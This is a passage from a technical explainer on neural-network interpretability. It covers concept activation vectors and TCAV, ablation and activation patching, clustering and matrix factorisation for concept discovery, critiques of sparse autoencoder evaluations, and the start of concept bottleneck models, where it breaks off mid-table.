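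The result holds for a direction, which isn't always the same as a concept. At (0, 3), outside the region, raising x2 by 1 moves the activations from (3, 0) to (4, 0) and the output from 3 to 4. The derivative along (1, −1) is still 0 there, but it no longer measures the effect of x2, which now moves the activations along (1, 0). A researcher who found the direction in one region and tested it in the other would wrongly conclude that x2 doesn't matter.

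### Testing with concept activation vectors

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) turned this kind of derivative into a test for image classifiers called TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). It can be used to check, for example, whether stripes matter to how a network recognizes zebras.

The researcher collects striped pictures and random pictures, and trains a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart by their activations at one layer. The classifier separates the groups with a flat boundary, and the concept activation vector (CAV) is the vector perpendicular to that boundary, pointing towards the striped pictures. Stripes needn't have been a label in the network's training, and a few dozen pictures can be enough.

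Next, the researcher takes pictures of zebras and computes, for each picture x, the derivative of the zebra score along the CAV:

S(x) = (gradient of the zebra score at the activations of x) · CAV

The gradient lists how fast the zebra score changes with each activation, and the dot denotes projection. If S(x) is positive, a small step in the "striped" direction raises the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which S(x) is positive. A TCAV score near 1 suggests that stripes raise the zebra score, one near 0 suggests that they lower it, and one near 0.5 suggests that they have no consistent effect.

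Any two sets of pictures yield a CAV, even if the "concept" pictures have nothing in common. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a new set of random pictures each time. They then use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5 by more than chance would explain. In one layer of an image classifier, the concept "dotted" scored high for zebras but failed this test. A concept that passes isn't necessarily important, because with enough runs even a small but consistent departure from 0.5 becomes statistically significant.

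To check TCAV against a known answer, Kim and colleagues wrote captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. They trained four networks, each with a different share of the correct captions replaced by random words. Then they tested the networks on pictures without captions, where a network that had relied on captions would do badly. For cabs, all four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption, and the TCAV scores matched this. For cucumbers, the networks relied more on the picture as the captions became less reliable, and the TCAV score for the picture rose too.

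They also showed 50 people saliency maps, which highlight the pixels with the most influence on a prediction. The participants correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were "very confident" about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. Nobody asked them to interpret TCAV scores, so this doesn't show that people understand TCAV better. TCAV's agreement with the known answers is better evidence for the method, but the two concepts in that test, a photograph and a caption, are unusually easy to separate.

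### How the choice of examples changes the result

A CAV depends on the non-concept examples as much as on the concept examples. This is easiest to see in a common variant that needs no classifier and subtracts the average activations of the non-concept examples from those of the concept examples. Suppose a researcher tests "x2 is positive" in the toy network, with (2, 1) as the concept example, which has activations (3, 1). The table shows the results for three possible non-concept examples, none of which has a positive x2.

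| Non-concept input | Its activations | CAV | Derivative of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −1) | (1, 3) | (2, −2) | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (2, 0) | 2 |
| (3, 0) | (3, 3) | (0, −2) | −2 |

Only the first row correctly shows that x2 has no effect in this region. The non-concept input in that row has the same x1 as the concept example. Those in the other two rows differ in x1 as well, so their CAVs also reflect the effect of x1. The significance test wouldn't detect this mistake if all the random examples came from a pool resembling (1, 0), because every run would produce a positive derivative and a TCAV score of 1.

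Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, derived how the averages and spread of both sets of examples determine the CAV. They then built an attack that manipulates the CAV to push the derivatives for chosen classes towards a chosen sign. The attack worked on an image classifier. It shows how far this dependence can go in the worst case, but does not show how large the error is in ordinary use.

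*Navigating Neural Space* (2022) notes that the best layer for a CAV depends on the concept, since simple concepts appear in earlier layers than abstract ones. In *Explaining Explainability* (2024), Nicolson and colleagues derived conditions under which a concept's CAVs in two layers are inconsistent, so TCAV can give conflicting results across layers. They also found that CAVs can depend on where in the picture the concept appears, and that they mix up related concepts. If most striped objects in the examples are animals, the "striped" direction will also partly represent "animal", and a high score for zebras will be hard to interpret.

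Some of the variation is sampling noise. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, proved that the variance of a CAV falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples, and confirmed it on images, text, tables and mixed data. But they showed that the TCAV score may stay unstable however large N becomes. For example, suppose the estimated CAV for x2 in the toy network is (1.01, −0.99) in one run and (0.99, −1.01) in the next. The gradient is (1, 1) for every input, so the derivative is always 0.02 in the first run and −0.02 in the second. Both are close to the correct value of 0, but their signs differ, so the TCAV score is 1 in the first run and 0 in the second.

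### A smoother test

Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, trace this instability to the counting rule. Each input casts a vote of 1 if its derivative is positive and 0 otherwise, however small the derivative is. Suppose the true derivative for an input is μ, and the estimate from N examples varies around it with a standard deviation of σ/√N. If the errors follow a normal distribution, then

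probability of a vote of 1 = Φ(√N·μ/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If μ is positive, the probability approaches 1 as N grows. If μ is 0, it is Φ(0) = 1/2 for every N, so more data leave the vote a coin toss.

α-TCAV replaces the all-or-nothing vote with Φ(α·S(x)), where α controls how sharply the vote switches from 0 to 1. A very large α recovers the original TCAV. One recommended choice divides each derivative by its standard deviation:

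score = average of Φ(S(x) / standard deviation of S(x)) over the inputs of the class

With a standard deviation of 0.05, the derivatives of 0.02 and −0.02 in the toy network give votes of 0.66 and 0.34 instead of 1 and 0. A derivative of 2 still gives a vote of practically 1. Each vote is the probability that the true derivative is positive, under the method's assumptions and with no prior expectation about the sign.

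Based on the same analysis, Schnoor and colleagues recommend using all the available examples for one CAV, rather than the usual practice of splitting them into many sets and averaging the results. Splitting makes each set smaller and its CAV noisier, which moves the average score towards 0.5. With one CAV and a smaller α, their score has the same expected value as the average over many CAVs and no larger variance.

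They tested this on photographs of birds, with ten attributes, ten bird classes and 250 redraws of the examples per setting. The original TCAV varied most between redraws, and α-TCAV with the smaller α varied least. The ranking of the concepts hardly changed, so earlier conclusions about which of several clearly different concepts matters most probably still hold. Smoothing doesn't correct for badly chosen examples. When the researchers compared birds with and without an attribute within each species, they often got considerably different results than when they pooled all species. In the pooled comparison, the direction partly reflected which species tended to have the attribute.

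### Regions instead of directions

A CAV also requires a flat boundary between examples with the concept and examples without it. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) explains why such a boundary may not exist, using a classifier for tigers, lions, cows and zebras. Training encourages the network to separate the four classes, but does not require it to put the two striped classes, tigers and zebras, on the same side of a flat boundary.

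Suppose the average activations are (1, 1) for tigers, (−1, −1) for zebras, (1, −1) for lions and (−1, 1) for cows. A straight line can separate any one class from the other three, because each class is at one corner of a square. But no line can separate the striped animals from the plain ones. The point (0, 0) is halfway between tigers and zebras and also halfway between lions and cows, so it would have to lie on both sides of the line.

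Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the direction with a region, which may have a curved boundary or consist of several separate parts. A function called a kernel measures how close two activation vectors are, and a classifier based on it assigns a new vector to the concept if it lies among the concept examples. In their experiments, these regions described the location of concepts more accurately than CAVs did. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, apply a related idea to language models without using labels. They describe activation space as many clusters, each with its own centre and directions of variation.

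A concept region with a curved boundary has no single direction along which to take a derivative, so Crabbé and van der Schaar's TCAR score is instead the share of a class's examples that fall inside the region. If nearly all zebras fall inside the "striped" region, the score is close to 1, even if the later layers don't use stripes at all. TCAR therefore measures how much a class and a concept overlap in a layer, and it can't replace TCAV as a test of whether the model uses the concept.

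### Removing and replacing activations

TCAV predicts the effect of a very small step, which can differ from the effect of a realistic one. If the toy network's output were ReLU(a1 + a2 − 5), the total inside the ReLU at (2, 1) would be −1, so the output and its derivative in every direction would be 0. Yet raising x1 from 2 to 3 would raise the output to 1. Interventions avoid this problem because the researcher can make a change of realistic size.

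An ablation removes a direction v from an activation vector a by subtracting the part of a that lies along v:

a′ = a − (a·v / v·v)·v

At the input (2, 1), the toy network's activations are (3, 1). Removing the component along (1, −1) gives (2, 2), and the output stays at 4. Removing the component along (1, 1) gives (1, −1), and the output falls to 0. Like the derivatives, the ablations show that the network uses the direction for x1 and not the direction for x2. But no ReLU neuron can output −1, so the rest of the network never receives (1, −1) in normal use. A large drop in performance after an ablation may come partly from activations that the later layers have never received. Researchers often replace a component with its average instead of removing it, as Arora and colleagues did in their study of verb agreement.

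Activation patching replaces activations in one run with those from a run on another input. A researcher can patch a whole layer, a single neuron or only the part along a direction. If s is the activation vector from the other run, patching along v gives

a′ = a + ((s·v − a·v) / v·v)·v

Suppose we patch the direction (1, 1) from a run on (3, 0), with activations (3, 3), into the run on (2, 1). The projection rises from 4 to 6, the activations become (4, 2) and the output rises from 4 to 6. The network would have the same activations and output for the input (3, 1), which takes x1 from the first run and x2 from the second. This match is much stronger evidence of use than a change in output alone. Lee and colleagues make it part of their definition of use, which requires an intervention on a concept to produce the change in behaviour that a change in the concept itself would produce. They also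 give the general formula for patching several directions at once, in a method called DAS. It applies a learned rotation to the activation space, swaps some of the new coordinates between the runs and rotates the result back.

Interventions can still mislead when other parts of the network compensate for the change. Suppose the toy network also has a backup neuron that receives x1, computes ReLU(2·x1 − (a1 + a2)) and adds the result to the output. Since a1 + a2 is never smaller than 2·x1, the backup neuron outputs 0 for every input, and the network behaves as before. But if a researcher removes (1, 1) at the input (2, 1), a1 + a2 falls to 0, the backup neuron outputs 4 and the network's output stays at 4. The direction then looks irrelevant, although it carries the whole output in every normal run. If the researcher holds the backup neuron at its original value of 0 during the ablation, the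 output falls to 0, which reveals the error. In a large network, however, researchers may not know which parts to hold fixed.

The opposite error occurs when a patch acts through a normally inactive pathway. Suppose we add a third neuron, a3 = ReLU(−x1), to the original layer, so that the output is a1 + a2 + a3. When x1 ≥ |x2|, a3 is 0, so projecting the activations onto (1, −1, 1) gives 2·x2, just as projecting onto (1, −1) did before. Training a probe only on inputs from this region therefore cannot show that the third weight should be 0.

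The inputs (3, −1) and (3, 2) give the activations (2, 4, 0) and (5, 1, 0). The output is 6 for both, since x2 has no effect. Patching the direction (1, −1, 1) from the second run into the first raises the projection from −2 to 4 and gives the activations (4, 2, 2). The output rises to 8, which wrongly suggests that the network uses x2. The whole increase comes from the third neuron, which the patch has pushed to a value it never has for inputs in this region. TCAV would give the same wrong result, because the derivative along this direction is 1. The risk of this error is greatest when a program searches for the direction whose patch has the largest effect, since that search favours pathways like this one. Patching all three activations at once avoids the error, because the vector becomes (5, 1, 0) and the output stays at 6.

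## How are concepts discovered without labels?

Probes and concept activation vectors can find only concepts that a researcher has thought of and can illustrate with examples. If a network that reads X-rays relies on a marker that one hospital leaves in the corner of its images, a researcher who tests only for medical concepts won't discover this. Discovery methods use no labels and look for a limited number of parts that together can rebuild a layer's activations. A person or a language model then names each part after looking at the inputs in which it is most prominent.

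Kůr and colleagues describe most of these methods as a pair of functions. An encoder E turns an activation vector into k numbers, one for each candidate concept, and a decoder D turns those numbers back into an activation vector. Together, E and D form an autoencoder. The k numbers don't have to lie between 0 and 1, so getting concepts in the formal sense requires a further step, such as a cut-off. The methods differ mainly in which functions they allow as E and D.

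### Clustering image segments

ACE, a 2019 method by Ghorbani and colleagues, starts with photographs of one class, such as zebras. It cuts each photograph into segments, runs each segment through the network as a separate image, and groups the segments whose activations are close together. One group might contain patches of striped coat and another patches of grass. TCAV then estimates how much each group matters to the network's prediction of the class.

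A standard way to form such groups is k-means, which places k centres in activation space to minimise the sum of squared distances from each activation vector to its nearest centre. As an autoencoder, k-means encodes each vector as 1 for its nearest centre and 0 for all others, then decodes it as that centre. In the toy network, the activation vectors for the four inputs in the first section are (3, 1), (3, 3), (2, 0) and (3, 0). With two centres, k-means gives (3, 3) its own centre and puts the other at (2.67, 0.33), the average of the remaining three vectors. The network outputs 4, 2 and 3 for those three vectors, but would output 3 for all of them if they were replaced by their shared centre, because clustering discards differences within a group. Clustering also puts each segment in only one group, so a patch that is both striped and yellow can't count towards both concepts.

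### Adding up non-negative parts

ICE, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2021, lets several concepts be present at once in varying amounts. It arranges the activations for pictures of one class in a table Z, with a row for each position in each picture and a column for each filter. It then looks for two smaller tables, V and U, that contain no negative numbers and minimise

‖Z − V·U‖²

where ‖ ‖² stands for the sum of the squared entries. Each row of U is a direction in activation space and serves as a concept. Each row of V lists how much of every concept is present at one position, so ICE can also highlight where in a picture a concept appears. The technique is called non-negative matrix factorisation. Because nothing is negative, parts can only add to each other and never cancel.

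In the toy network, the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1) rebuild all four activation vectors exactly. For example, (3, 1) = 2·(1, 0) + 1·(1, 1). The neurons' own directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), also rebuild them exactly, so ruling out negative numbers doesn't remove the ambiguity described in the first section. ICE only finds directions without negative numbers, so it can't find (1, −1), which tracks x2 when x1 ≥ |x2|.

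In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) object that such methods often extract concepts separately for each class. If a method finds a "wheel" concept for buses and one for cars, the explanation doesn't show whether the network uses the same concept for both.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder learns far more directions than the layer has neurons but uses only a few of them for any one input. The design is based on the superposition hypothesis, under which each activation vector should be a sum of a few directions from a long list.

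For an activation vector a, the encoder and decoder compute

z = ReLU(W·a + b)

â = z1·d1 + z2·d2 + … + c

Here z lists the activations of the learned features, d1, d2 and so on are their directions, and W, b and c are further numbers that training adjusts. Training minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ·(z1 + z2 + …)

averaged over many activation vectors. The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty that pushes most feature activations to zero, and a larger λ leaves fewer features active. Training must also keep the directions at a fixed length. Otherwise it could evade the penalty by making every z smaller and every direction longer.

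The penalty also makes feature activations too low. Suppose a single feature is active, its direction has length 1 and its correct activation is 3. If its activation is z, the loss is (3 − z)² + λ·z, which is smallest at z = 3 − λ/2. Several variants avoid this by limiting the number of active features in another way.

| Variant | How it limits the active features |
|---|---|
| TopK | Keeps the K largest activations for each input and sets the rest to zero |
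| BatchTopK | Keeps the largest activations across a batch of inputs, so that K are active on average |
| JumpReLU | Gives each feature its own learned threshold and outputs zero below it |
| Matryoshka | Orders the features in nested groups, each of which has to rebuild the activations by itself |

These dictionaries of directions are large. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on a layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B that represents each word fragment as 2,304 numbers. The autoencoders had 73,728 learned features, of which 80 to 320 were active at a time, depending on the setting. Transcoders have a similar structure but predict a component's output from its input instead of rebuilding one set of activations.

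### How learned features get their names

73,728 features are too many to inspect by hand, so researchers use language models to describe them, as Bills and colleagues did for neurons. Korznikov and colleagues sampled 200 features from each autoencoder and gave a language model up to 15 of the passages that most strongly activated each feature. The model wrote a short description of the feature, such as "math expressions". The researchers then gave a second copy of the model the description and 100 new passages, half of which activated the feature, and asked it to identify which ones did. The feature's interpretability score is the share of passages it classified correctly.

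A description that is far too broad can still score very well, as it can with some of the neuron scores that Oikarinen and colleagues tested. For example, a feature might respond only to cats but be described as "animals". If one random passage in 100 mentions an animal, that description scores 99.5% on average.

### Feature absorption

A learned feature can also fail to activate on some inputs that its name covers. In an invented layer, "animal" has the direction (1, 0) and "dog" adds (0, 1). A cat produces the activations (1, 0), and a dog, which is also an animal, produces (1, 1). An autoencoder with one feature for each property would rebuild both vectors exactly, but so would one whose features have the directions (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71), where the second is (1, 1) scaled to length 1.

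| Input | Activations | One feature per property | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0) | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Dog | (1, 1) | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1.41 |
| Penalty for a dog | | 2·λ | 1.41·λ |

The alternative has a lower penalty and fewer active features, so training favours it. Its first feature responds to cats, horses and birds but not to dogs, though a language model would probably name it "animal". This is called feature absorption, because the dog feature has absorbed the animal property. Korznikov and colleagues list it among the documented failures of sparse autoencoders. It can arise whenever one property implies another, as "dog" implies "animal", and more data wouldn't fix it because it follows from the sparsity penalty itself. Matryoshka autoencoders aim to reduce it by requiring their first, small group of features to rebuild dogs as well as cats without using more specific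 features.

### From rebuilt activations to outputs

A reconstruction is useful for explaining a model only if it preserves what the rest of the model uses. To test this, researchers replace the activations with their reconstruction and let the remaining layers, g, compute the output. Kůr and colleagues distinguish three errors, each a root mean square over a set of inputs:

- The reconstruction error is the distance between the original activations and the rebuilt ones.
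- The fidelity error is the difference between the model's output and the output from the rebuilt activations.
- The completeness error is the smallest difference from the model's output that any function of the k concept values could achieve.

They prove that

completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error

where L is the Lipschitz constant of g, a number such that g never enlarges the distance between two activation vectors by more than a factor of L. The first inequality holds because decoding the concept values and applying g is one way of getting from the values to an output, and the best way can't be worse. The second follows from the definition of L. Moving the activations by the reconstruction error moves the output by at most L times as much.

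In the toy network, g adds the two activations, so an error of a given length changes the output most when it is the same in both. For example, the error (1, 1) has length √2 and changes the output by 2, so L = 2/√2 = √2. The table shows what happens to the input (2, 1), which has activations (3, 1) and output 4, if the autoencoder keeps only one direction.

| Direction kept | Rebuilt activations | Reconstruction error | Output | Fidelity error | Bound |
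|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (2, 2) | √2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| (1, −1) | (1, −1) | 2√2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Keeping (1, −1) gives a fidelity error equal to the bound, because the lost part, (2, 2), lies along the direction g is most sensitive to. Keeping (1, 1) loses (1, −1), which doesn't affect g's output, so the fidelity error is 0 even though the reconstruction error is sizeable.

Real errors fall between these extremes. Kůr and colleagues split the image classifier ResNet-50 before its final layer and applied five discovery methods, including k-means, non-negative matrix factorisation and a sparse autoencoder. The fidelity error was about a quarter of the bound. At an earlier split it was about a tenth, partly because errors at different positions in the image cancelled out. These ratios hardly depended on the method or the number of concepts. A low reconstruction error therefore guarantees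 good fidelity if L is small, but a high one doesn't prove that fidelity is poor.

Concepts can be complete even if the network doesn't use them. Suppose the toy network's data contain only inputs with x1 = x2, both positive, and the autoencoder keeps only the direction (1, −1). At the input (1, 1), the autoencoder rebuilds the activations (2, 0) as (1, −1), and the output falls from 2 to 0. But the concept value, a1 − a2, is 2, the same as the original output. The two are equal for every input in these data, so the completeness error is 0. The network doesn't use this direction, and the concept value predicts the output only because x1 and x2 are equal in these data. Completeness also doesn't make concepts understandable. If each neuron is taken as a concept, the concepts rebuild every activation vector perfectly and so have no error of any kind, however hard the neurons are to understand.

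### When contributions add up to the prediction

Many explanations divide a prediction among concepts, for instance by attributing so many points of a "zebra" score to stripes. ICE computes a concept's contribution as

(average amount of the concept in the picture) × (projection of its direction onto the class weights)

The class weights are the numbers the last layer multiplies the averaged activations by to get the class score. The concepts' contributions and a constant add up exactly to the score for the rebuilt activations, which differs from the original score only by the fidelity error.

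Kůr and colleagues show when this works in general. The decoder followed by g must be an affine function of the concept values, meaning a weighted sum with fixed weights plus a constant. ICE meets this condition, as does a sparse autoencoder at the last layer before the class scores, but converting the scores into probabilities violates it. When the condition holds, three common ways of measuring a concept's contribution agree: adding the concept to an empty input (insertion), removing it from the full one (occlusion), and multiplying its value by the derivative of the output.

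If it doesn't hold, they can disagree badly. Suppose the toy network's output were ReLU(a1 + a2 − 3), with the two neurons as concepts. At the input (2, 1), the activations are (3, 1) and the output is 1.

| Method | Contribution of a1 | Contribution of a2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Occlusion | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Derivative × value | 3 | 1 | 4 |

None of the totals equals 1. Neither neuron alone raises the sum above 3, so insertion assigns zero to both, while occlusion credits each with the whole output. Kůr and colleagues also derive a bound on this discrepancy for smooth non-linear functions, but with a non-linear decoder on ResNet-50 the bound was hundreds of times larger than the actual error, so it has little practical use there.

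Contributions can add up to the correct output and still mislead. With the toy network's original output, the ICE-style parts (1, 0) and (1, 1) each contribute 2 at the input (2, 1), for a correct total of 4. But as long as x1 ≥ x2 ≥ 0, the amount of (1, 0) is 2·x2. The method therefore credits half of this prediction to a part that depends only on x2, although x2 has no effect on the output in this region. If x2 rises, (1, 0) contributes more and (1, 1) contributes less by the same amount. The neurons' own directions would split the 4 into 3 and 1.

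Parchami-Araghi and colleagues change the model to remove the remaining gap between the original and the rebuilt prediction. They insert a sparse autoencoder into an image classifier and pass only the rebuilt activations to the later layers. For each image, these layers amount to a weighted sum whose weights depend on the image, so the concepts' contributions add up exactly to the class score, even when the autoencoder is several layers before the output.

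### A test with known answers

Nobody has a list of the features that a real network uses, so researchers can't check directly whether a sparse autoencoder has found them. Korznikov and colleagues therefore built artificial activations from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and made each activation vector by adding up about 20 of them in varying amounts. They trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder on these vectors, giving each the correct number of features (3,200) and the correct number to use at a time (about 20). Then they found the learned direction closest to each true one by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

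In the simpler version, where every true feature was equally common, the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but found almost none of the true directions. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a match with a similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9% of them, which shows that the problem was solvable.

In the second version, some features appeared in 6% of inputs and others in only a few per million, which is closer to what researchers see in language models. All four autoencoders explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7 to 9%, almost exclusively the most common ones. Each feature counts equally in these percentages, however often it occurs. At the frequencies used in the experiment, the most common 8% of features account for a little over half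 of all occurrences, and the most common 43% for nearly 99%. Someone who wants to describe typical inputs therefore loses less than the recovery rates imply, but someone searching for a rare concept would probably not find it.

The true features in this test occur independently of each other, unlike those in real networks. Korznikov and colleagues argue that correlations would make recovery even harder. On a separate synthetic dataset with correlated features, TopK again came closest to the true directions. On a real language model, however, it did no better relative to partly random versions of itself than the other kinds did relative to theirs.

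### Partly random autoencoders

For that comparison, Korznikov and colleagues restricted the training of some parts of the autoencoders. In the frozen decoder version, they fixed the feature directions at random values and trained the rest. In the soft-frozen decoder version, the directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting points. In the frozen encoder version, they fixed the encoder weights that govern when each feature activates. If the usual metrics measure how well an autoencoder has learned a model's features, fully trained autoencoders should score clearly better than all three versions.

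The sparse probing metric picks the single feature that best separates texts with a concept, such as a profession, from texts without it. It then measures how well that feature alone predicts the concept, where guessing would score 0.5. The causal editing metric tests the effect of transferring feature activations from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The edit succeeds if the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language.

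In the main comparison, the partly random versions scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained versions. They scored 0.69 on sparse probing, compared with 0.72, and 0.73 on causal editing, compared with 0.72. The next table gives separate results for BatchTopK in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
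| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The headline scores for probing and editing come from different versions, and no single version matches full training on every measure. The frozen decoder nearly matches full training in probing but is far behind in editing. With the frozen encoder, only about 30% of features had an interpretability score above 0.7. Full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 in sparse probing and 20 of 30 in causal editing, across two models, three layers and two kinds of autoencoder.

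The soft-frozen version is also only partly random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can be written as 0.8·r + 0.6·u, where r is the random start and u can be any direction at right angles to r, determined by training. Its similarity to u is then 0.6, while two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. So a soft-frozen feature can learn quite a lot about a concept. The frozen decoder is the stricter test, and its probing score of 0.69 is the most troubling result for sparse probing as a metric. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this score to chance, because among tens of thousands of features, some will correlate with almost any concept.

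### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model rather than the autoencoders. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, so the resulting models can't have learned anything about language. They then trained sparse autoencoders on these models' activations and had a separate language model describe 100 features per autoencoder.

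The descriptions scored about as well as those for the trained model in many settings, especially in the larger models. A control fed the network new random noise for each occurrence of a word, so "dog" had no consistent representation. Scores then fell nearly to chance.

The control suggests that random models score well because even random layers transform a word fairly consistently, as long as it enters the network as the same vector each time. An autoencoder can then learn a feature that responds to "dog", and the description "the word dog" gets a high score because it is accurate. But the feature reflects the input text and is not evidence of what the model learned.

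Heap and colleagues did find that they could distinguish the trained models from the random ones by measuring how widely each feature's activation was spread over different words. In the trained models, the spread grew from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the random models it stayed low, because most features responded to only one word or a handful. They consider the spread a rough indicator of abstractness, but it has an obvious weakness, since it was also wide in the pure-noise control.

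### How far the criticism reaches

According to a commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other researchers who work with sparse autoencoders accept the random-transformer result as valid but attribute part of it to the procedure that writes and scores the descriptions. This second-hand defence is compatible with the conclusions of Heap and colleagues, who question the scores and explicitly don't claim that sparse autoencoders fail to capture what trained models have learned. Heap and colleagues also cite a study of chess in which Karvonen and colleagues extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones, though chess positions differ greatly from text.

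Another possible defence is that features work in groups, so nobody should expect one feature to match one concept. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by letting the probe use five features instead of one. The fully trained version was then 3 to 8% better than the best partly random version, a gap they regard as marginal. In layer 12, however, the gap for BatchTopK grew from 4% with one feature to 6% with five, so the learned features seem to combine somewhat better.

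Noise in the metrics makes small gaps hard to interpret. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, reran the evaluations in SAEBench, the standard test suite, on an unchanged autoencoder for the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. Two single scores in one-feature sparse probing had to differ by about 0.035 before the difference was reliable. The gap between 0.69 and 0.72 is smaller than that, so it is weak evidence either that full training helps or that the two are equal.

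Two of the suite's metrics failed outright. Both remove selected features and measure how this affects probes for particular concepts. With 500 features removed, their scores fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one. Chanin also compared four nearly identical autoencoders, training each three times. On many metrics, a different autoencoder scored best in each of the three rounds. A new design's small advantage over an old one on such a metric may therefore be due only to the random start.

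These tests show that good reconstruction and good benchmark scores don't establish that an autoencoder has found the features a model uses. Korznikov and colleagues likewise call their work a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders. It is still unknown how many of a trained autoencoder's features correspond to something the model computes, and the synthetic results don't provide an estimate for real models.

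### Different runs, different features

If the features belong to the model, independent training runs should find the same ones. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run had a feature whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most features reappeared in either almost every run or almost none, and the first group was larger.

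This is evidence against the strongest reading of the soft-frozen results, that feature directions barely leave their random starting points. Suppose two runs start a feature at unrelated directions, r1 and r2, and both move it towards the same direction u as far as the limit of 0.8 allows. The feature ends up at 0.8·r1 + 0.6·u in one run and 0.8·r2 + 0.6·u in the other. The similarity between these is only about 0.6·0.6 = 0.36, well below 0.7. The stable features in GPT-2 must therefore have moved much further towards directions that the data determine.

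Gerasimov and colleagues also compared switching off some stable features with switching off four times as many unstable ones, to make up for the unstable features' lower frequency. Removing the stable features harmed both the reconstruction and the model's next-word predictions much more. Descriptions of unstable features often concerned fragments of spelling, and 39% of them contained the word "substring", compared with 11% for stable features.

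Although the directions of unstable features differed from run to run, together they covered much the same part of activation space, so the features weren't simply noise. Different runs may produce different decompositions that work equally well, like the two ways of writing (3, 1) in the first section. No direction in one of those pairs has a similarity above 0.71 to any in the other, yet both pairs span the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data, in which the autoencoders recovered the shared subspace but not the individual features. Claims about such features may therefore be reproducible only when they concern the subspace rather than a single direction.

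The share of stable features depends heavily on the settings. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, after training on a billion word fragments, about 64% of features were stable when 64 could be active at a time, about 56% when 128 could, and almost none when 256 could. Statistics from a single run predicted fairly well which features would reappear, so researchers may not always need to train dozens of autoencoders to find out.

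### Newer remedies

Gerasimov and colleagues used their measurements to build a more stable autoencoder. They pooled the features from several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often and briefly trained the resulting autoencoder. It reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary autoencoder and was competitive on SAEBench. With further training, some of its features shifted back towards less stable directions, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction.

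Another approach, by Fel and colleagues, ties the learned directions to typical points in the data. Its success in improving stability is already disputed. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) cites a paper from the same year that attributes the improvement to the choice of starting values and the design of the metric.

Korznikov and colleagues recommend training the three partly random versions alongside any new autoencoder and reporting the gap on each metric separately. Heap and colleagues want comparisons with randomised models to become routine. Chanin found that a newer form of sparse probing was the most reliable metric in his audit, and suggests that other metrics follow its example of using 113 datasets instead of 5. But even this metric did not reliably separate variants of the same design.

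Stability across runs doesn't solve the problem that Heap and colleagues raised. A random transformer also represents each word consistently, so several autoencoders trained on it might well agree on a feature for "dog". *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* therefore also tests what features do, by removing a feature in one run and its closest match in another and comparing the effects on the model's output. In DINOv2, an image model, a larger share of matched pairs passed in layer 11 than in layer 6. It is still unknown whether people would give both features in such a pair the same name, because the available images lack detailed enough labels for parts and textures.

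## What changes when a model is built to predict through concepts?

Engineers can build a network whose predictions have to pass through concepts, instead of searching a finished network for them. A concept bottleneck model predicts a value for each concept on a fixed list and then predicts the label from those values alone. It still has the form f(x) = g(h(x)), but h(x) is now a list of concept values that people can read. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues named the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). Researchers had built similar models for faces and animals in 2009, but ordinary neural networks soon became more accurate.

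Training requires examples with both a label y and annotations c for every concept. Koh and colleagues compared three training schemes. In the table, L_Y measures the error in the label and L_C the error in the concepts.

| Scheme | h minimises | g minimises |
|---|---|---|
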